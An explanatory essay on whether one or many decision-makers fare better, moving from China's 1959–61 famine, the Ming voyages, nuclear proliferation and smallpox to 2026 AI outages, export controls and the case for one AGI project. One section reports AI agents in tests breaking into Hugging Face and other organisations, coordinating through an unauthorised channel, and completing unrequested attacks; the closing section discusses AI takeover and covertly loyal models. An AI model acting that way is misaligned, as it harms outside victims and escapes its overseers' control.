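The maize blight of 1970 destroyed about 15 per cent of the expected crop in the United States but caused no famine. China's grain harvest per person fell by about the same proportion in 1959, and tens of millions of people starved. The United States was far richer and fed much of its maize to animals, but the countries also differed in who decided where food went. In China, a committee of about seven men made nearly all such decisions for more than 650 million people.

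### China's famine of 1959–61

By 1959 the Chinese government controlled how people grew, stored and ate food. Peasants ate in communal kitchens. The government barred them from keeping private stores of grain, selling grain or moving elsewhere to look for food. After each autumn harvest it took a share for the cities, export and its reserves. If a village then ran out of food, only the government could send more.

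Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied 19 provinces where about 87 per cent of the famine's deaths occurred. Officials had exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrialisation that Mao Zedong launched in 1958. The researchers therefore estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also distrusted the official death records, so they used the 1990 census to compare the number of survivors from each birth year in 511 counties.

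They found that the countryside had enough food on average. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, enough remained for 2,329 calories per person per day. That was above the 1,871 calories they considered enough for heavy labour and healthy children, and far above the 804 they considered the minimum for avoiding mass death, though 804 seems too low for anyone to live on for long. Zhang Shufan, who headed the government of Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, later recalled that countless people had starved there, but not for lack of grain (Cai, in *Community Elites and Collective Action*).

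Death rates during the famine were also, unexpectedly, higher in provinces that grew more grain per person. In normal years, grain production per person and death rates were unrelated. During the famine, for a given population, twice as much grain was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths. Counties with good soil and weather for grain showed the same pattern, with fewer survivors among people born in the famine years.

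Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, usually from harvests at least two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. They illustrate the result with an example of two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets quotas that would give all three places equal amounts on average.

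| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota taken or supplied | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, yet people starve in the region that grew the most. Dividing the actual harvest equally would give each region 112 tons. In the 19 real provinces, the harvest fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, but the government took more grain because it raised its share from 19 to 24 per cent.

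By a rough calculation, the fixed quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. On that estimate, most of the deaths had other causes, such as the policies of the Great Leap. The figure also combines the effects of taking too much grain and sending relief too late, two mistakes that cannot be separated in the data.

The quotas were rigid partly because information travelled slowly. War had wrecked the transport network, and a political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who estimated harvests. The rigidity was also meant to discourage false reports. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages and over-reported them to win promotion, and they had less reason to do either if quotas ignored their current reports. But this also meant that quotas did not adjust when the reports were accurate.

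One warning did reach the top in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine with the other leaders at a meeting in Lushan. Many of them didn't believe that harvests had fallen, and argued that any problem came from enforcing the collective system too weakly. Mao dismissed Peng, and that autumn's grain collection went ahead. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside, drawing down its reserves and importing food.

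### What local officials changed

China's counties were all under the same central government, but some officials softened its policies. Hu, Yao and You (2023), in *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine*, used more than 1,200 volumes of local records to identify which county leaders came from the province where they served. Death rates in normal years were similar whoever governed. During the famine, counties led only by home-province officials from 1950 to 1958 lost about 10 fewer people per thousand each year than counties led only by outsiders. This is a large difference, since the death rate rose by 17 per thousand on average.

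Home officials adjusted grain collection to the actual harvest, while outsiders did not. They also made smaller cuts to disaster relief spending, and fewer people in their counties had been persecuted in the 1957 purge. Hu and colleagues suggest that home officials knew more about local conditions and cared more about the people they governed.

Counties with home officials might have differed in other ways that protected them. To address this, the researchers compared counties captured shortly before and shortly after the Communist Party decided in October 1948, during the civil war, to send northern officials to govern the areas its army was about to capture. The two groups showed a similar difference. Mao had chosen outsiders because he doubted the loyalty and competence of local party members. This strengthened his control but also removed people who might have reduced the harm from his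 mistakes.

Rugged terrain also protected some villages, saving more than 4.6 million lives, according to research reported in History Today's *Famine Within Reach*. Places that were easy to reach by road, rail or water suffered more if their senior leaders were aligned with Mao. The same routes could have carried relief, so isolation helped only because the government was taking food away.

Other estimates are in dispute. Cao, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Clans and Calamity*, found that deaths rose less in counties with more clans, whose members could help each other. *Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture China* (2024) finds instead that clan areas coped poorly and suggests that clans were also a means of social control. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed about 17 per cent of the excess death rate to the political rank of provincial leaders, some of whom took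 extra grain to advance their careers. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, later warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable (*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, 2023). Meng and colleagues had cited Kung and Chen's result as complementing their own, but their estimate doesn't depend on it.

Estimates of the number of deaths in the famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million, and the highest is about 10 million above what most experts believe, according to London Review of Books' *Tombstone*. The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) reports that articles in party journals have questioned whether a massive famine happened at all. A government that suppresses the record of a mistake makes it harder for its successors to avoid repeating it.

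Meng and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies. But markets with many independent traders can also fail. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's finding that people starved in Bengal in 1943 partly because rural labourers could not afford food from regions with a surplus.

### Why Europe's divisions may have helped it

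China's emperors also made decisions for a whole civilisation, and several historians think Europe gained because nobody there could. Their usual example is the end of the Ming voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven large fleets to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages and later restricted the building of ocean-going ships.

Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that this decision became irreversible because it applied everywhere. No shipyard outside the court's control could keep building such ships and show what China was losing. Christopher Columbus, by contrast, could look for another sponsor after the king of Portugal turned him down, and he eventually persuaded the rulers of Spain. Europe was a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because a project needed only one approval to go ahead.

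Joel Mokyr applies a similar argument to ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). A thinker whose own ruler banned his work could move or publish abroad. After the Inquisition forbade the printing of Galileo's books, a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden brought out his last major work in 1638. This required connections between the countries as well as borders, since readers elsewhere had to be able to buy and understand the book. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) traces Europe's later growth to the fact that no empire reunited it after Rome fell.

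Diamond thought that mountains and indented coasts had kept Europe divided, while China's geography favoured unity. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested this with a model of how states form and expand across Eurasia. Terrain alone produced a divided Europe and a united China in the model, but so did the distribution of fertile land, especially the rich farming region in northern China. The model supports Diamond's explanation of why Europe was divided, but it doesn't test whether division made Europe richer or safer.

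The division was deadly. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed several million people, perhaps a fifth or more of the population of the German lands. But unity did not spare China from war. The Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, a fight for control of the empire, killed at least 20 million. A count of wars between states would leave out deaths like these, which come from having a single throne to fight over.

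Hindsight also makes the Ming court look more foolish than it was. The voyages were expensive, brought in little revenue and competed for money with defence against the Mongols. Nobody in 1433 could have known that ocean trade would transform the world. Columbus wrongly believed that Japan was about a quarter of its true distance from Spain. The Portuguese experts who rejected his plan were right that his ships could not reach Asia, and he and his crew survived because an unknown continent lay in the way.

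Spain profited from his mistake, but the diseases and conquests that followed killed most of the people of the Americas. When any one of several rulers can launch a venture, as in the unilateralist's curse, it may harm people none of them consulted. Judging Europe's success only by its effects on Europeans therefore overstates the benefits of having many decision-makers.

There are also too few cases to separate the effect of political division from everything else that distinguished Europe. Europe was divided for about a thousand years after Rome fell without pulling clearly ahead of China, and India was often divided too but did not industrialise first. Division may have helped at a certain time, along with printing, trade and overseas conquest. The history shows how a second decision-maker can take up an idea that the first rejected, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often this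 happens or how often the idea is worth taking up.

### More nuclear-armed states

A second decision-maker with nuclear weapons can do irreversible harm. The first bombs came from the Manhattan Project, a single American effort that some people now propose as a model for AI. The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a slow spread could make the world safer, although most people assume that each new nuclear state makes war more likely.

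He reasoned that states start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory. A state that attacks a nuclear power cannot expect one, and the closer it comes to winning, the more likely it is to provoke a nuclear reply. Nuclear weapons also reduce the need to seize territory for protection. Because a few surviving missiles can do enormous damage, each side can predict how destructive a war would be without knowing exactly how strong the other is.

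Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, because each of the two knows who its main rival is and doesn't have to guess what its allies will do. He thought smaller nuclear states would not upset this balance, since they could not match the United States or the Soviet Union simply by combining their forces.

His argument holds only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack for the attacked state to strike back. If either side could destroy the other's weapons first, each would have a reason to attack before the other did. A new nuclear state with a few missiles at known sites may be in this position.

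Scott Sagan, whose work on redundant guards raised similar doubts about safety measures, disputed Waltz's picture of how states behave. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which he and Waltz debate the question, Sagan argues that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. Waltz focuses on what a sensible government would choose. But even a leader who dreads nuclear war can have a faulty warning system, so Sagan examines whether the armed forces will do what the government chose.

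On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system, and screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

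The officers' caution supports Waltz, and the error supports Sagan. The outcome depended on the officers having enough time to consult separate sensors that did not share the fault. A missile launched from a Soviet silo would have taken about half an hour to arrive. One fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan could arrive in less than ten minutes, leaving far less time to catch a similar error.

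Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Nobody knows how likely a nuclear state is to start a nuclear war by accident, but even a small risk adds up. If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year for each state, a figure chosen only for illustration, two states would have an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one such war in a century, and the present nine would have a 59 per cent chance.

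Waltz could also be right that nuclear weapons make war rarer but wrong that their spread saves lives. Two rivals might have a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that would kill two million people. If nuclear weapons cut that chance to 0.2 per cent but raised the death toll of a war to fifty million, expected deaths would rise from 40,000 a year to 100,000. Peace since 1945 is evidence about how often nuclear states fight, but not about how much harm a failure of deterrence would do.

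### A disease that every country had to defeat

Smallpox eradication needed many governments to act together, because the disease could spread from any country that still had it to those that had eliminated it. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign, smallpox was still spreading in about thirty countries and killing around two million people a year. Eradication was a weakest-link good, so a single government could have prevented it by refusing to let vaccinators in.

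If each of thirty countries had a 98 per cent chance of eliminating smallpox, independently of the rest, the chance that all thirty would succeed would be only 55 per cent. But health workers could return to a country after a failure. If every country that failed had a second attempt with the same 98 per cent chance, the chance of eliminating smallpox in all thirty would rise to 99 per cent. Ethiopia's government was initially reluctant because it gave malaria priority, and its campaign did not start until 1971. The last natural case occurred in neighbouring Somalia in 1977.

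The governments shared a goal, but their health workers could use different methods. The original plan was to vaccinate most of the population. In late 1966, a team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine instead looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. This worked so well that the campaign adopted it elsewhere. If a central plan had required mass vaccination everywhere, the campaign might have missed the better method.

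One region's refusal to vaccinate can bring a disease back to other countries. In 2003, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine was unsafe. The virus spread from northern Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of it, and polio has still not been eradicated.

Eradicating smallpox required action in many countries, but once the disease was gone from the wild, the remaining virus was safer in very few laboratories, because each one that kept it was another place from which it could escape. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching smallpox from a laboratory in her building. Over the next few years, dozens of laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only one in the United States and one in Russia officially held any.

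### Comparing the cases

Three conditions explain these outcomes better than the number of decision-makers, which does not predict them well: whether decision-makers received information that contradicted them, whether anyone could stop a mistake, and whether others could carry on after one decision-maker failed.

| | Contrary information | Ability to stop | Others able to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
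| China's famine | Leaders received a warning and rejected it | Only the central leadership could end the policy, though some local officials softened it | Other countries still had grain to sell |
| Ming voyages | No independent Chinese fleet could show what the court had given up | A later emperor could have reversed the decision while the shipyards survived | European states sent their own ships |
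| False alarm of 1979 | Satellites and radars contradicted the screens | Officers cancelled the alert in minutes | Perhaps nobody, after a full nuclear war |
| Smallpox eradication | Health workers searched for remaining outbreaks | Governments could change a method that was failing | Other countries could continue, but could not finish the job alone |

More decision-makers can improve all three, but only if they are free to disagree. China had thousands of county officials in 1959, but many had learned from the purge two years earlier to keep quiet. At the American headquarters, a few officers in one chain of command could check the screens against independent sensors.

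The third condition matters most when the first two fail. China's leaders ignored the warning and were slow to stop, but in 1961 they could buy grain abroad because their quotas had applied only in China. A world government that made the same mistake everywhere would have had no other country to buy grain from.

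## Failures of AI services and AI developers since 2025

A company that loses one AI model can switch to a rival's if the rival's still works, just as China turned to foreign grain in 1961. Switching was harder on 3 September 2026, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning.

### Three failures in one morning

OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Anthropic runs Claude, and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) runs Grok. All three services fail fairly often, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that failing together was unusual. The times below are the companies' own, as reported in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be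 a wake-up call*.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |

Some outlets give recovery times that differ from the companies' own. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* puts full restoration at 12:38 p.m., two and a half hours after the latest time the companies gave. The failures were partial. Only some Claude models returned errors, and most of those had recovered by 8:25. OpenAI applied a fix at 8:17 but then had a second period of errors.

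SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "compute partners", the companies that use its computers, without naming them. Anthropic is one of these partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre about as powerful as 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But SpaceXAI has more than one data centre in Memphis and did not say which had failed, and Anthropic did not name an outside supplier when it explained its own trouble. OpenAI didn't blame one either, according to a WIRED report reposted by Fast Feed.

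Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. Some reports blamed Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no matching incident in Microsoft's public history. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says the timing could be a coincidence, or the services could share a dependency that doesn't appear on any public status page.

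Over the 90 days to early September, ChatGPT was unavailable for about eight hours and Claude's website for about thirteen. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to be down together for about three minutes in that period. On 3 September, their outages overlapped for up to 93 minutes, as much as we would expect from independent failures in about eight years. An overlap that long is unlikely but quite possible by chance, especially since outages tend to happen during working hours.

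Coincidence is a much weaker explanation for Claude and Grok, which began to fail four minutes apart. If each had four serious outages a quarter at random times, two would start within five minutes of each other about once in 200 years. Even if every outage fell in the busiest quarter of the week, this would happen about once in 50 years. People look for coincidences after they have happened, so these figures exaggerate the case for a shared cause. Even so, Memphis is more likely to have connected Claude and Grok than to have connected either of them with ChatGPT.

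Users who lost Claude and Grok seem unlikely to have overloaded ChatGPT, although ITPro reports that some people suggested this. ChatGPT is much larger. Downdetector's American reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. If those numbers are even a rough guide to how many people use each service, users switching from Claude and Grok would have added less than a tenth to ChatGPT's load.

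When an AI service fails, its users could overload another by switching to it. In June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity went down under a surge of requests on the same day that ChatGPT and Claude failed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

Having several suppliers did not always help on 3 September. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies, yet it had problems that its maker attributed to Claude and Grok. Duke University's *AI* (2026) records trouble with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services. Google's Gemini would have been a better backup that morning, since Google reported no general outage, but a customer could hardly have known this in advance. Notebookcheck recommends keeping a small model on one's own hardware. Such a model is less capable but needs no data centre. It would be a fallback, like the paper forms that British health staff used during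 Microsoft's outage two months later.

### Suppliers behind the suppliers

Other outages that summer did come from suppliers. On 23 July some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services had errors over almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced them to an infrastructure provider that it didn't name. The provider's maintenance system had changed more network equipment than intended, which cut off traffic to and from one region. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic activated in other regions and dropped traffic there too. Protective measures also worsened several of the larger outages at cloud companies.

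Two days earlier, unintended maintenance by a provider had stopped some people from signing in to ChatGPT, although OpenAI reported that those already signed in could continue. On 28 August Anthropic blamed an "upstream cloud provider" for trouble with two of its services. These cases show that suppliers' faults can disrupt AI companies' services, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic were affected by the same supplier.

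An AI company can reduce this risk by using several clouds. Anthropic also relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one data centre would not necessarily stop Claude everywhere. But a new cloud provider may depend on one of the company's existing suppliers. The Information reported on 31 August that Anthropic had reached a $35 billion deal for computing power with Lambda, a cloud company backed by Nvidia. Nvidia was also supplying the chips and holding the lease on the data centre.

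Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, which makes their customers less dependent on Nvidia. However, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures those chips as well as Nvidia's, and it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A developer that uses three cloud providers and three chip designs can therefore still depend on a single chip manufacturer and a single supplier of that manufacturer's machines.

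If TSMC stopped production, the chips already in use would keep running, and ChatGPT and Claude would stay online. But every major developer would soon struggle to expand or to replace worn-out equipment, and a comparable factory takes years to build. A data centre failure is sudden and leaves less time to react, but developers have far more alternatives, and engineers can often repair the fault in hours.

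Companies also train their models on much of the same public text, which may be one reason the models choose the same wrong answers in tests. If a false claim about a medicine spread across thousands of websites, rival companies' models could all learn it. The companies' status pages would show no fault, and a doctor who checked the claim with a second model would get a confident confirmation.

Developers share outside testers too. Incidents during tests at Meta and Google in 2026 both involved Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI systems. Under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, it had also assessed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this doesn't link it to the tests that went wrong at those companies. A contractor with several clients can use what it learns at one to help the others, but it can also repeat the same mistake at all of them. Because both incidents involved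 Irregular, they are weaker evidence about Meta and Google than two unrelated incidents would be.

### Models withdrawn by order

Customers can also lose access to an AI service that has no technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model.

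The government cited national security. Fable 5 was a general-use version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep people from using its full cybersecurity abilities. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that people could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

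In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first order (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. At the failure rate shown on Claude's status page, ordinary faults would take about eight years to cause 18 days of downtime.

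Most customers had an easy substitute because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to find every program that used the suspended models, move that work to another model and record the change. It warned that some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might depend on Fable 5 without having chosen it. Companies also had to check that their contracts and data rules allowed the substitute. A business could switch in minutes if it had already tested an older model, but it had little choice except to wait if its product relied on abilities that only Fable 5 had.

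A second American supplier protects a customer against an order aimed at Anthropic alone, but offers less protection if the government applies the same reasoning to every developer. Anthropic argued that applying the order's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. For a bank in London, the American government is therefore a possible common cause of failure at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, even if their data centres are separate. The bank would be less exposed if it used a model from another country or ran one on its own computers.

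The speed of the shutdown could also be a safety benefit. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, they could have cut off access for hundreds of millions of people in an evening with one letter to one company. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. And if Anthropic was right that rival models offered similar help, the order removed only one of several sources of the danger. Having several suppliers reduces the risk of losing a useful service by mistake, but it also makes a harmful one harder to withdraw. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process.

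President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged this in court. Press reports at the time described Claude as the only frontier model available on the Pentagon's classified networks. If so, the Pentagon depended on a single supplier whose terms it would not accept.

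Companies also do this to one another. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding-tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still get some access through other companies and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini, so it lost a popular product but not its whole business. A buyer who checks only how often a supplier's computers break down would miss the risk in all three cases. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a director at a software support company, makes the same point about Fable and Mythos, though the writer's employer may gain from such worries.

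### When the models themselves act without permission

The most serious AI incidents of 2026 were security breaches during testing, not outages. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. It reported a fourth incident in September. Including Meta and Google, at least four developers had problems during tests within one year.

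The number of incidents depends on how many risky tests people run and how carefully they run them, so having more developers does not necessarily cause more incidents. If five developers each run 200 such tests a year and one test in 500 goes wrong, they can expect two incidents a year between them. A single developer that ran all 1,000 tests with the same care could also expect two.

A single developer might need fewer tests than several rivals who duplicate each other's work, and it might feel less pressure to hurry. But it might also repeat one bad procedure many times. Researchers would need to know how many tests each developer ran to find out which effect is larger, and the companies have not published comparable figures. Anthropic's several incidents at least show that one company can fail repeatedly on its own.

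The attack on Hugging Face also shows that the number of companies can be a poor measure of the number of actors. One company was running about 1,200 agents. If any one of them can do harm alone, adding agents raises the risk just as adding governments does in the unilateralist's curse. But the agents were far from independent. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. Hundreds of them joined in when they could have acted as checks on one another.

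The case for several independent parties is stronger for exposing failures. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the company would have been more able to keep the incident quiet, and more likely to miss it. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own reports on the same day as OpenAI's. In September Britain's AI Security Institute reported on its pre-release tests of a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with some safeguards switched off. In simulations, this version completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

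None of these parties was a rival developer. Victims and outside evaluators could also expose the mistakes of a single AI project, if they were free to publish and the evaluators had access to its models. A government that ran the only project might control both the access and the freedom to publish. It could classify the evaluators' findings and ask a victim to keep quiet for national security reasons. Exposure depends on someone outside the developer having the evidence and not needing the developer's permission to publish it.

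Rivals have helped in a more limited way. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models and published what they found, including Anthropic's finding that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse. Each company had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults, but either could have refused access. Competition may also encourage disclosure indirectly. Anthropic's announcement of 30 July came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and the publicity may have pushed Anthropic to review its own tests or announce sooner, though the timing alone can't establish this.

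There is no centralised AGI project to compare with these companies, and a few incidents from one summer are not enough to estimate how many such a project would have had. Like the outages, all the known break-ins were small enough for their victims to recover from, so they provide little evidence about irreversible errors. Even comparisons between existing developers are unreliable, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and made public. A company that has reported four incidents may be more careless than one that has reported none, or it may have searched its records more thoroughly.

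## Arguments for one advanced AI project or several

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual work that people do. A centralised AGI project would let only one organisation in a country or bloc train the most capable AI models. No such project is known to exist, so the choice between one project and several rests on arguments about which outcomes each would make more likely.

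Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the choice for the West, which in practice means the United States. The American government could centralise development by merging the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson consider how centralisation would affect racing between developers, the concentration of power and the security of the models against theft. Their best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but they stress that they could easily be wrong.

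### Racing at home and abroad

A company that expects a competitor to release a model first has a reason to skimp on safety tests. A single project has no domestic competitor, and in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team without rivals takes no risk. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit in practice, because teams inside the project could still compete and the government could restrain several companies through regulation without merging them.

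Competition can also make developers more careful. They may look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or make safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. But the evidence that a very capable AI is safe might be so technical that only a few hundred people could check it, so customers would have to trust a regulator or an outside evaluator.

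Merging the American companies into one project could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. The project could pool the companies' computers and move faster, which might make the race less dangerous, because a country with a long lead has time to pause. Suppose the leading American company is twelve months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. If a merger saved six months and China did not respond, the lead would grow to eighteen months. The project could then spend nine months on safety tests and still finish nine months ahead. But if China merged its own companies and saved eight months, the lead would shrink to ten.

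The merger might also save less time than its supporters hope, since large government projects tend to be bureaucratic and fewer developers would try fewer ideas. China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would struggle to explain to voters why the project should pause for six months, however large its lead.

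### Concentration of power

Competing companies have to sell their best models or lose customers to rivals. A single project could reserve its best models for itself and the government, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to become more entangled with the government than any of several companies would, because senior officials would have only one to deal with.

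Critics of a single project worry especially that a small group could use it to seize power permanently. Anyone attempting a coup today needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and many may refuse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that AGI could automate much of this work, including policing, propaganda and military tasks. An insider could also train the models to secretly obey him while appearing to serve everyone. Without rival developers, fewer independent experts could detect this.

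Elected politicians might not be able to supervise such a project closely. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Well-designed rules could reduce these dangers by requiring the project to publish what its models can do, letting many companies sell access to them, and forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful. It would not have to compete, as a company with rivals does, so it would offer access only because a policy required it, and that policy could be changed.

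Several companies would not necessarily keep each other in check. If AI began to speed up its own improvement, the leader might pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. One proposal would require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so a copy of them is a copy of the model. Rising costs could also reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice its training cost, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

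Abuse of power is a danger only if people can control the AI. If an AI pursued its own goals and took over, its developers' political ambitions would hardly matter, so the importance of this danger depends on how likely such a takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many writers on the subject give. They say that they have not modelled the trade-off.

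### Keeping the weights secure

Someone who stole the weights of a very capable model could remove its safeguards or use it to build a better model. Fewer projects mean fewer security systems that could fail. A single project could also spend more on security than any of several smaller ones and get more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with greater effort. If it became very large, its many employees and buildings would also give them more ways to get in.

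Suppose spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, they might divide their effort and have a 33 per cent chance of success at each. If the three attempts succeed or fail independently, the spies still have a 70 per cent chance of stealing the weights from at least one project. Three projects are as secure as one only if the chance of theft from each is below 21 per cent.

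This comparison exaggerates the risk if the easiest model to steal is far behind the best. But several projects can balance each other's power only if their models are similarly capable, and then a theft from any of them is about equally serious. So anyone who wants several projects to balance power has to show that all of them can be secure.

Hadshar and Davidson think this is possible because the government could provide or require strong security at every company, though they say they are not experts. They expect a single project to protect its weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have a stronger reason to steal them.

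### Drawing from an urn

Critics of the note think it underrates the best argument for a single project. They argue that if any misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) could cause a catastrophe, every additional project that builds one adds to the risk. They compare this to the urn in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from which people draw balls without knowing which are deadly. Each ball is an advanced AI, and the deadly ones are misaligned.

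If five independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here the total risk is the same even if all five developers agree that a 5 per cent risk is worth taking.

The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. An engineered virus might spread worldwide before anyone could make a vaccine, and an AI might gain control by threatening a few important people instead of defeating an army. If so, completing a well-behaved AI three months before someone else completes a dangerous one might give little protection.

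A single project could also stop after a warning without a domestic competitor overtaking it. It could examine each model closely, use the safe ones to improve its methods, and train a more capable model only when it was confident in the result. This would reduce both the number of times a new model could cause a catastrophe and the risk each time.

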